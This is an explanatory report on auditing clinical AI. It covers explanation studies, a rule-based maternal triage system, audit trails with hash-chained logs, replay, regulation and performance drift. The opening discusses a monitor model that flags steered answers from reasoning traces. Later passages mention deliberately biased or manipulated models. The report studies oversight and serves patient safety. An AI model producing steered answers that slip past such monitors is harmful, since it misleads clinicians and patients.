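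A hospital could have another model read the traces and flag suspect answers. In the study, such a monitor caught 78% of steered answers, with a false alarm rate of 5%, when given an open model's trace and a description of what to look for. Given only the visible answer, it caught at most 32%. But if one answer in 100 were steered, only about 14% of the flags would be correct even with the trace and description (0.78 true flags and 4.95 false ones per 100 answers).

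Another test changes the medical facts in the question. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model's reasoning still discussed the acute form, and its answer stayed the same. In 72.9% of cases across the models they tested, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change.

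That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edits and judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of them. The answer therefore usually didn't need to change, and a faithful explanation needn't mention a new age or sex that makes no difference. The stronger evidence is that accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers corrupted the written reasoning or didn't ask for any. Most of the 14 models were small, several were old, and the researchers could not read the reasoning of the three commercial ones.

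### Answers tied to sources

A reviewer can check a model's claim against a source without knowing how the model produced the claim. In a source-linked system, software searches a collection of guidelines, papers or patient notes and passes the most relevant extracts to a language model, which writes an answer with a reference for each claim. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a design that also records each source's provenance (its author, date, version and strength of evidence), which auditors could use later.

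The source cited for an answer may not exist, or may not say what the answer attributes to it. It may support the claim in general but exclude patients like this one, such as those with kidney failure. The search may also have missed a newer guideline that contradicts the source. If the source is the patient's own record, the extract may accurately reproduce an error in the record.

Alu and Oluwadare contrast their design, which would let the model reason only from retrieved texts, with systems that add citations after the model has reached an answer. But telling a language model to use only certain extracts does not stop what it learned in training from affecting the answer. Alu and Oluwadare list citation accuracy among the unsolved problems and have not built a prototype.

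Checking sources takes time, and doctors may not do it thoroughly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 study of 46 physicians, covered 736 decisions on skin conditions. The physicians were not told that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model helped overall but also led them to rely on it when they should not have. To limit the reading, the researchers left out questions with more than five cited passages, about 11% of the total, but a doctor in a busy clinic would have no such limit.

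### What clinicians do with explanations

Doctors want AI to explain its diagnoses, but they may not use the explanations to catch errors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. Half of them trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

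A physician who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may have made the same error without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who didn't see the suggestion made the same error in 19 of 47 (40%). Experiments therefore need a comparison group to show how many errors the advice caused.

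Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each participant saw some cases without AI, some with a sound model and some with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heat maps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

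The biased model did much more harm than the sound one did good, and the heat maps did not significantly change that harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps showed the model using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The maps therefore gave clinicians the information they needed to reject the model's advice.

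*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with written explanations. The trial randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table compares this trial with the 2023 experiment and with a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, which is included in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026).

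| Experiment | Explanation | Change with AI alone | Change with AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, sound AI | Heat map | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI | Heat map | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Neurosurgeons | Heat map | +5.2 points | +6.0 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | +5.0 points | +12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Their data support an advantage over a ranked list of five diagnoses, but not over a diagnosis given alone. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% of the time when it came alone, and 63% to 80% of the time when it headed the list.

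Part of the gain came from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It had no advantage in the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, but there were fewer of these cases and most were easy.

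Heat maps have a mixed record in newer work too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that used manipulated AI output. Heat maps reduced how often junior radiologists followed that output from 41.7% to 20.0%, but readers overall were still misled in about one in five manipulated cases. Radiologists may be better placed than hospital doctors to notice when a map highlights the wrong thing. In the neurosurgeons' study, by contrast, 31% of the decisions that readers changed because of the explanations got worse.

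Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the system's explanations became more detailed. In the only study Ud Din and colleagues found that put heat maps into routine emergency work, 45 physicians changed none of their diagnoses. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies of how explanations from all kinds of AI affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

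Explanations that make the reader compare alternatives look more promising. Some systems show similar past cases with known diagnoses, and others present the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In one study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the study had only 16 readers. The review's most rigorous trial of an example-based method had 118 participants, who were not medical experts.

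### A triage system with written rules

Another approach is to split the work so that people can read the part of the system that makes the decision. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, TRACE, at Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. TRACE flags messages that may describe an emergency. Nurses and doctors review the flags and make the final decision.

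TRACE went live in June 2026 and handles each message in three steps. First, a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, translates the message into English, because patients write in seven languages and often use Roman script for Indian ones. The model then uses a fixed vocabulary to identify symptoms, and notes context such as the stage of pregnancy. Clinicians wrote this vocabulary, which links 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. Finally, ordinary software applies rules that clinicians also wrote, 231 of them at the start. For example, "Bachcha move nahi kar raha" becomes "reduced fetal movement", which is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

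A rule, not the language model, decides whether a message is an emergency. The explanation names the rule that triggered the flag, so this part of it is faithful by design. The model can still misread a message, but a nurse can check its reading, such as "severe hypertension", against the patient's words in a few seconds.

An emergency missed in the development tests shows how this helps. The message said that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. The translation was sound, and the model correctly extracted "severe hypertension" and the pregnancy. But the rule that makes severe hypertension an emergency covered only patients enrolled in the high-risk pregnancy programme, and this patient was enrolled under general health, so no rule fired. The clinicians, not the engineers, needed to fix this by extending the rule to all pregnancies.

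Other errors had different causes. The system missed an overdue pregnancy because its vocabulary had no entry for one. The engineers were responsible for fixing another error, a false alarm raised when someone asked what to do about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs and the model recorded "breathing difficulty" in the mother.

The researchers compared four designs on 427 messages, including 147 emergencies. Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

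| Design | Precision | Recall | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of danger signs (the old system) | 65.4% | 56.5% | 64 | 44 |
| Language model that reads the rules and decides | 58.6% | 83.7% | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE without context from the message | 62.6% | 81.0% | 28 | 71 |
| TRACE | 62.0% | 81.0% | 28 | 73 |

Writing the rules down produced most of the improvement. A language model that read the rules and made its own decision missed four fewer emergencies than TRACE and raised 14 more false alarms, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting the task therefore made errors traceable without a measurable loss of accuracy, though it cost about 50% more per message. Two clinicians independently labelled the messages and agreed on only 83% of them, so some of the apparent errors are disputable.

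By the time of the paper, TRACE had handled 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as unnecessary, compared with 38% in the test. The test messages may have been harder, or busy nurses may have let wrong flags stand. Jagga and colleagues say nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but a nurse who trusts the system may not notice one. A trial of the whole WhatsApp service will look at patients' outcomes.

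Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch. According to the paper, they can do so without causing new errors elsewhere or running a costly evaluation, but the claim about new errors is too strong. In the development tests, another rule flagged any prolonged bleeding after birth and raised a false alarm, and widening the blood pressure rule could do the same. But because the rules are ordinary software, clinicians can run a changed rule over thousands of saved extractions at almost no cost and see which decisions change.

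### Must a high-stakes model be inspectable?

Some researchers hold that nobody should use a model that people can't read for decisions this serious. Jagga and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which argues for models that are interpretable from the start instead of explanations added afterwards. An added explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong somewhere, and a clinician can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient. If the model consists of written rules, a reviewer can find a fault and correct it before it affects another patient.

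The main reply is that a readable model can still be a bad one. Publishing the weights of the first Epic Sepsis Model would have revealed that it used antibiotics as an input, but only comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes could show how many cases it missed. No one can write rules that diagnose from the pixels of a scan as well as a neural network does, and TRACE itself needs a language model to read the messages.

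Others therefore put testing ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work, and the same standard could apply to software. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that verification is a more reliable route to trustworthy AI, and that explanations can make people worse at detecting AI errors. Its evidence includes a study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they saw a biased model with explanations. But accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations, so the study shows only that they failed to help.

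Testing covers only the cases in the test, so a biased model can score well if the test data has the same bias as the training data. Noora Health also couldn't have learned from an overall recall of 81% that it was missing high blood pressure in women outside one programme, or how to fix this. Checking each subgroup would have found the gap, but only if someone had thought to define that subgroup and had enough cases in it.

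Where written rules perform about as well as an opaque model, as they did in the triage test, a hospital loses little by choosing the rules, and its own clinicians can correct the errors. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, go further and propose building clinical systems around a core of fixed rules, with language models checking the results against the patient's circumstances, but they offer no test data. For AI systems that read medical images, hospitals have to rely mainly on local testing. A heat map can still help a developer discover that a model relies on bone density, but the experiments so far give hospitals little reason to rely on heat maps as a safeguard in patient care.

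## Recording what the system did

An audit trail should contain what an investigator will need to answer their questions. Unlike a nurse or doctor, who can question an output while it is on the screen, an investigator arrives days or months later and has to work from whatever the hospital stored.

| Question | What to store |
|---|---|
| What did the system see? | Each input with its unit, the time staff measured it, the time it reached the model, and any value the software filled in for a missing item |
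| Which version ran? | The versions of the model and of the software that prepares its data, any recalibration formula, and the alert threshold |
| What did it output? | The raw score or text, what appeared on the screen, and any abstention with its reason |
| Who saw it, and when? | The time the output appeared, the screen it appeared on, and who opened it |
| What did they do? | The reply to the alert, any reason for dismissing it, and the orders that followed |
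| What happened to the patient? | Later diagnoses, transfers to intensive care and deaths |

The record should also include scores that trigger no alert. A log that contained only alerts would have had no entry for the sepsis cases that the first Epic model missed at Michigan.

The log also needs to record both when an alert was sent and when someone opened it. If a server sends an alert at 03:15 to a screen that nobody opens until 06:00, a log with only the first time makes it look as if the night nurse ignored a warning for almost three hours. The laboratory, the health record and the model often run on different clocks, and a ten-minute difference can make an antibiotic order appear to follow an alert that it preceded.

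### Extra fields for language models

*Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* (Frutuoso, 2025) gives a checklist for research teams that use language models. It covers the provider, the model version and date, where the model is hosted, the prompts, the settings, the retrieved texts with their source identifiers, the timestamps, and each version of the output. A hospital needs to record all of these, plus the model's tool calls and the clinician's edits.

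The stored prompt should be the complete text the model received, including the vendor's standing instructions, the patient data the software inserted, and what the doctor typed. A vendor can change the standing instructions without changing the model's version number.

The guidelines that a system retrieves also change. Alu and Oluwadare propose logging every update to the system's sources, so that an auditor can see what guidance was available on the day of a recommendation.

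A tool call is a request the model sends to other software, such as a query for the patient's medication list. Suppose the query fails and the model writes "takes no regular medication". Someone who reads only the note might think the model invented the statement. The stored call would show that the model received an empty reply, which suggests a different fix.

Recording edits matters because the signed note mixes the model's work with the doctor's. Without the original draft, an investigator can't tell whether the doctor typed a wrong dose or missed one the model wrote. The hospital can also store any reasoning the model wrote, but only as another output, since it may not describe what led to the answer.

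Under one item on Frutuoso's checklist, researchers are supposed to confirm that their prompts contain no identifiable patient data. This doesn't carry over to patient care, because a prompt for a visit note consists largely of such data. The hospital therefore has to protect the log as carefully as the medical record.

### A missed alert, reconstructed

In this invented incident, a hospital's sepsis model is designed to take lactate readings in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and a normal result is below about 18 mg/dL. At midnight the laboratory switches to millimoles per litre (mmol/L), a unit about nine times as large. At 03:10 a patient's result comes back as 4.0 mmol/L (36 mg/dL), which is dangerously high.

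The software passes the number to the model without converting it, and the model treats it as 4.0 mg/dL, a low result. At 03:15 the model estimates the patient's risk of sepsis at 6%. The alert threshold is 15%, so no alert appears. At 08:20 the day team moves the patient to intensive care with septic shock.

The investigator opens the entry for 03:15 and finds a lactate of 4.0 with the unit mmol/L. The documentation for that model version lists mg/dL. The mismatch suggests a cause but doesn't show that it mattered, so the investigator reruns the same version with a lactate of 36. In this model, each mg/dL adds 0.06 to the log-odds of sepsis:

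−2.72 + (36 − 4) × 0.06 = −0.80

Log-odds of −0.80 correspond to a risk of 31%, about double the threshold. With the right unit, the alert would have appeared at 03:15, five hours before the transfer. The log cannot show whether the night team would have acted on it.

The investigator then searches for every score since midnight that used a lactate value in mmol/L. This is probably the most valuable step, because some of those patients are still on the wards with risk scores that are too low.

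| Missing from the record | What the investigator can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| The unit | Whether the input was wrong. A lactate of 4.0 looks like an ordinary low result, and the model seems to have misjudged a sick patient |
| The value the model received | Why the score was low, if the laboratory has since converted old results and the health record now shows 36 |
| Scores below the threshold | Whether the model gave a low score, was out of service, or raised an alert that never reached the ward |
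| The threshold | Whether a score of 6% should have triggered an alert |
| The software version | Whether an update that night caused the error instead of the laboratory |
| The outcome | That there is anything to investigate |

### Replay and why it fails

Rerunning a stored case is called replay. The investigator should first run the case with nothing changed. If the model doesn't return the original 6%, something is missing from the record, and a rerun with a corrected lactate value proves little.

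A model's inputs are commonly overwritten, because a health record is built to show the patient's current state. A corrected blood count, for example, may replace the one the model used. Late results cause a subtler error. If a nurse draws blood at 02:30 and the result arrives at 05:00, the laboratory may file it under 02:30, and a search for everything known at 03:15 will wrongly include it. Saving a copy of the inputs at the moment of scoring avoids both problems.

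Replay can also fail because the model is no longer available. Many language models run only on the vendor's servers, and once the vendor retires a version, the hospital can't run it. The same name may also refer to a newer version than the one that wrote the note. A hospital that runs an open model can keep a copy of the weights. Otherwise, it can ask for a contract requiring notice before retirement, so it can replay open cases in time.

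Most language models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct note on one run and a note listing a false allergy on the next. Storing the settings and the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence) helps reproduce an output, but hosted models can still vary slightly because the way a server groups requests affects how it rounds its calculations.

Replaying a language model therefore gives an estimate of how often an error occurs. If a false allergy appears in 15 of 20 runs, something in the prompt or the retrieved documents reliably produces it. If it appears in none of the 20, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)), so 20 runs could miss an error that occurs in one run in ten.

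### Can reviewers find causes from such records?

In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) tested whether logs could expose a problem they had planted in the data. They generated 1,000 artificial patients and made men less likely to return to hospital within 30 days than women of the same age, weight and health. They then trained two models to predict these returns, logged every prediction and compared what share of the actual returns each model predicted for men and for women.

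The gap was 26 percentage points for a logistic regression (p = 0.008) and 5.5 points for a random forest, which combines many decision trees (p = 0.57). The paper's abstract says that the logs revealed bias in both models, but the random forest's gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison needs only each patient's sex, prediction and outcome, so it doesn't test whether the other fields are useful. The researchers had planted the difference themselves, so they didn't have to work out where it came from.

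The triage system at Noora Health offers more practical support, because its developers could trace individual errors to the step that caused them. But they had built the system themselves and were examining it on test messages with known labels.

A hospital can run a stricter test on its own records. One team plants faults in copies of past cases, such as a changed unit, an outdated weight or the wrong model version. Investigators who don't know which faults were planted then look for the causes, with some fields in the records hidden at random. Comparing the share of cases they solve with and without a field shows whether that field is worth storing.

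### Detecting changes to the log

An audit trail is weak evidence if the people under investigation can edit it. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. A hash function converts any text into a short code of fixed length, its digest, and even a one-character change to the text gives a completely different digest. Each log entry includes the digest of the one before:

digest of entry n = H(contents of entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

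Suppose someone changes "mmol/L" to "mg/dL" in the 03:15 entry to hide the laboratory error. The entry's digest no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To cover this up, the person would have to recalculate every later digest. Anyone who controls the whole log can do so quickly and produce a new chain with no visible fault.

The defence is to send the latest digest regularly to someone outside that person's control, such as another hospital or an auditor. A digest from SHA-256, a widely used hash function, is only 64 characters long. If the hospital sends one every hour, a forger can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being detected.

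Ortiz-Gárces, Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale conversational data auditability via cryptographic commitments and hash-chained audit-ledger verification*, tested the method on 3.97 million records of public chatbot conversations. They grouped the records into blocks, combined each block's digests into one and chained the blocks together. Their software detected all five kinds of tampering they simulated, including altered records, broken links and reordered blocks. This was expected from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software worked. Without an outside copy for comparison, the software reports only that the log is internally consistent.

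A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the model stops for two hours, the entries before and after the gap still link correctly. Comparing the number of entries with the number of occupied beds would reveal the gap. False entries are harder to catch, because a wrong lactate value gets a valid digest like any other. If someone deletes the last 200 entries, the rest still form a valid chain. Detecting the deletion requires a copy of a later digest, or of the number of entries, kept outside the log.

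### Volume and privacy

A hospital that scores 500 inpatients every 15 minutes makes 48,000 records a day. If each record takes up 5 kilobytes, the total is 240 megabytes a day, or about 88 gigabytes a year, which fits on an inexpensive drive. Hashing would add only about 19 megabytes a day if the digests and labels took up about 390 bytes per record, as they did in Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues' study.

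Privacy is the harder problem because the log gathers sensitive data about every inpatient in one place, along with a history of which nurse dismissed which alert. The hospital can replace names with codes, limit access and record who reads the log. It should also decide in advance whether managers may use the log to discipline staff. If nurses expect managers to do so, they may give whatever reason for dismissing an alert seems safest, which would make the recorded reasons unreliable.

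A hospital can keep a log that nobody can alter and still meet its duty to delete patient data if it keeps the data in ordinary storage and puts only a digest of it in the log. The hospital can then delete the data when the retention period ends, and the log can still be verified. Alu and Oluwadare describe blockchain logs, in which many computers hold copies of each entry and nobody can ever remove it. They present this permanence as a strength, but it would be a serious fault if an entry contained a diagnosis.

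A plain digest can reveal the value it stands for, though. Lactate has only a few hundred plausible values, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues also tested HMAC, which mixes a secret key into each digest to prevent this. It slowed record creation by 14%, to about 5,800 a second. At that speed, a day's 48,000 records take about eight seconds.

A short retention period limits the damage from a data breach, but investigating failures that develop slowly requires old records. A hospital that deleted inputs after one year, for example, would have lost most of its evidence about the first Epic model before the first independent validation. One compromise is to delete the detailed inputs after a few years, keep the scores, versions and outcomes for longer, and exempt any case under investigation from deletion.

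### What to keep from an AI scribe

An AI scribe produces an audio recording, a transcript, a draft note and a signed note. The signed note becomes part of the medical record. How long the vendor keeps the rest depends on the product and contract, so a hospital has to ask separately how long the audio and the transcript are kept, and whether the vendor may use either for training.

The main argument for deleting the recording soon after the doctor signs is privacy. The recording contains everything said in the room, including remarks about relatives and things the patient asked the doctor to leave out. A voice can identify the speaker even without a name attached. Patients may say less if they know the hospital keeps the audio, and doctors may worry that a lawyer will replay an offhand comment.

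The case for keeping the audio is that no other record shows what people said. Suppose a note reads "continue apixaban" and the patient insists that the doctor said to stop. If the transcript reads "stop", the error arose when the model wrote the note. If it reads "continue", either the software misheard or the patient is mistaken, and only the audio can settle which. Omissions are also hard to detect without it, since nothing in the note shows that an allergy is missing. A hospital that deletes all its audio once notes are signed also can't measure how often its scribe is wrong.

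Audio takes up more space than scores do. At a modest quality of 32 kilobits a second, 1,000 consultations of 20 minutes come to 4.8 gigabytes, or 20 times the day's sepsis log. The cost is still small, so how long to keep recordings should depend on privacy. A reasonable policy is to delete most recordings a few weeks after signing, hold any that a patient or doctor has questioned, and keep a random sample for longer with the patients' consent. However, some errors are discovered only when the patient returns months later, by which time the recording may have been deleted.

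### The legal duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act includes a logging requirement that doesn't yet apply to clinical AI. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Under Articles 19 and 26, the maker and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

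The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that makers need were late. The new deadline for AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include emergency patient triage, have until 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same dates and confirms that they apply to deployers, which include hospitals.

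The duty may become narrower for medical devices, because the amending regulation allows the European Commission to limit individual requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market by the relevant date until their makers significantly change the design, with separate rules for public authorities.

Even when fully in force, Article 12 states what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring a product after sale, but does not list the fields a clinical system must store. A sepsis log that omits units might comply and still not show why an alert was missed. Logs kept for only six months would also be gone by the time a patient complained after a year.

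US rules on decision support have dealt mostly with disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certified health record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare payments. One criterion, *Decision support interventions* (2025), covers both predictive models and rules drawn from published evidence. It requires certified software to support "source attributes", which are facts about each tool.

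*HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists the facts about a model that users must be able to read in plain language, including its developer, funding source, intended use, uses to avoid, the data behind it, and whether it draws on demographic data. This information would help a hospital choose a model, but it doesn't include what the model did for a particular patient.

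Most of these duties are about to end. ONC published its final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and the old criterion applies until the rule takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that HTI-5 removes the source attributes and the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is a fair point about busy doctors, but the hospital committee that decides whether to buy a model is a more natural audience for the information.

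ONC kept two requirements that are closer to an audit trail. First, certified record software must still let users give feedback on evidence-based tools and let the hospital export that feedback with the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This doesn't apply to predictive models such as a sepsis score. Second, under ONC's privacy and security criteria, the software must log who viewed or changed patient data and be able to detect alterations to that log. Neither requires the software to store a model's inputs, version or score.

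ONC may propose further changes before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). For now, many of the removed capabilities will depend on contracts, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out. A US hospital that buys a risk score should therefore require an audit trail in the purchase agreement. The trail should include at least every score, even those below the threshold, with its inputs, units and model version, in a format the hospital can export and keep after the contract ends.

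## Detecting that performance has drifted

A hospital can use an audit trail to explain one missed alert, but it has to compare thousands of entries over time to learn whether a model is getting worse.

### What changes, and why

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines drift as a change in the distribution of patients' data, the frequency of the outcome, or the probability of the outcome for patients with the same data. A change in measurement or coding deserves its own row in the table because it can alter the data even when the patients stay the same.

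| What changes | Technical name | Example of a clinical cause | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Covariate drift | A hospital starts to admit many nursing home residents | Risks may stay accurate, but more patients pass the alert threshold |
| Prevalence | Target drift or label shift | A pandemic makes pneumonia far more common | Stated risks are too low |
| Link between findings and outcome | Concept drift | Vaccination makes the same infection less deadly | Stated risks are wrong for the patients affected |
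| Measurement or coding | Can look like any of the above | A scanner gets new software, or a hospital adopts new diagnosis codes | The model receives different values for the same patient |

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. Its clearest example of measurement drift comes from breast screening, where a software update to the mammography equipment slightly changed the images and an unaltered AI reader then recalled three times as many women.

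Real events often cause several kinds of drift at once. COVID-19 vaccination, for example, made the disease rarer and less deadly. A sepsis model can also cause its own drift, because its alerts change when patients get treatment and which tests doctors order. Rotalinti and colleagues say that nobody can reliably work out how much each cause contributes to a fall in performance.

### How far models have drifted

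Over long periods, models' predicted risks have usually become inaccurate before their ranking of patients has. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) followed seven models that predict sudden kidney damage in patients at US Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. The researchers built the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on each of the next nine years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75. But the injury rate fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overstated the risk. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have ended with an O:E ratio of 0.81.

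The overstatement grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports a similar pattern for deaths within 30 days. In that test, though, one regression with a penalty on large weights drifted no more than the random forest, so a hospital can't assume that every regression will drift more.

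Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a more extreme case. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. The predicted death rate rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. EuroSCORE's AUROC showed no steady decline. A surgical unit with average results in 2011 would have seemed to have 63% fewer deaths than expected.

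*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that estimates a veteran's chance of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. The VA uses the score for more than 5 million people, and the study counted the top 10% of scores as high risk. The positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for scores from December 2016 to 14.3% for those from December 2020, with about 18,000 more false positives.

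Almost all of that fall occurred because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans. In both years, the score flagged the same share of people and caught about 48% of events. The average predicted risk stayed at 3.7%, so the O:E ratio fell from about 1.0 to 0.8. The drop in the outcome rate probably explains why the drift persisted when the researchers retrained the model without the inputs they had linked to the drift.

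About two thirds of the fall in PPV had already appeared in the scores from December 2019, according to the yearly figures from Kolla and colleagues, who associate the drift with the pandemic. The 90-day period for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached the United States. A hospital that plots performance every month would be less likely to attribute drift to the wrong event.

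### The sepsis model that fell to 0.53

Ranking can also collapse if a model depends on data that suddenly change. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) reported a widely repeated fall in a sepsis model's AUROC, from 0.73 to 0.53. The model was a neural network that the researchers built with inputs similar to those of the Epic Sepsis Model, not Epic's product itself. They trained it on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and tested it on later patients without updating it.

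| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Neural network without diagnosis codes | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression without diagnosis codes | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

In October 2015 the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a newer edition of the international diagnosis codes. The network had been trained only on the old codes and could not use the new ones. Removing the codes avoided most of its decline and would have lowered its AUROC very little. With training data from all years, the network's AUROC was 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them.

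The logistic regression, the type of model Epic used, lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so the switch does not explain its decline. One possible cause is a change in the sepsis label. The study's definition of sepsis depends on when staff take samples for culture, and they took fewer in the first hours of intensive care. The average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission, so the outcome in later patients differed somewhat from the one the model was trained to predict.

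A pandemic can change a model's output within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, comparing the third week before each health system's first case with the third week after it. The share of inpatients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

The fall in patient numbers explains only part of this rise. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right, wrong or a mixture.

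### Four checks, from fastest to slowest

A hospital can start monitoring long before it knows patients' outcomes.

1. **Data quality, every day.** Software counts missing values, impossible values and changed units. A switch in lactate units would show up within a day.
2. **Inputs, every week or month.** The analyst compares recent patients' ages, test results and diagnoses with those from a reference period when the model worked well.
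3. **Outputs, at the same interval.** The analyst tracks the average stated risk, the share of patients above the alert threshold and the share of cases in which the system abstains. This check would have shown the COVID-19 surge in alerts within days.
4. **Performance, once outcomes arrive.** The analyst repeats the calibration checks and recalculates the PPV and sensitivity, overall and for each subgroup.

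Only the last check shows directly whether the model has become less accurate. The others give early warnings, many of which turn out to be unimportant. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes one such warning at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care organisation that uses a model to decide how often nurses contact patients with chronic illnesses. In mid-2023 its monitoring software detected a shift in the results of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test for tissue damage. Analysts reran the model on later patients with and without a correction for the shift. The account implies that the shift had little effect on the scores, because the model gave the test little weight.

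A hospital can save monitoring work by finding out before launch which input changes affect a model's performance. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built an AI agent that alters test images and measures the effect. A modest change in brightness cut a melanoma detector's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, so lighting is an obvious thing to monitor in a clinic that uses the detector. The agent's written report also needed checking, because it said the detector would miss one in three melanomas, when a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half.

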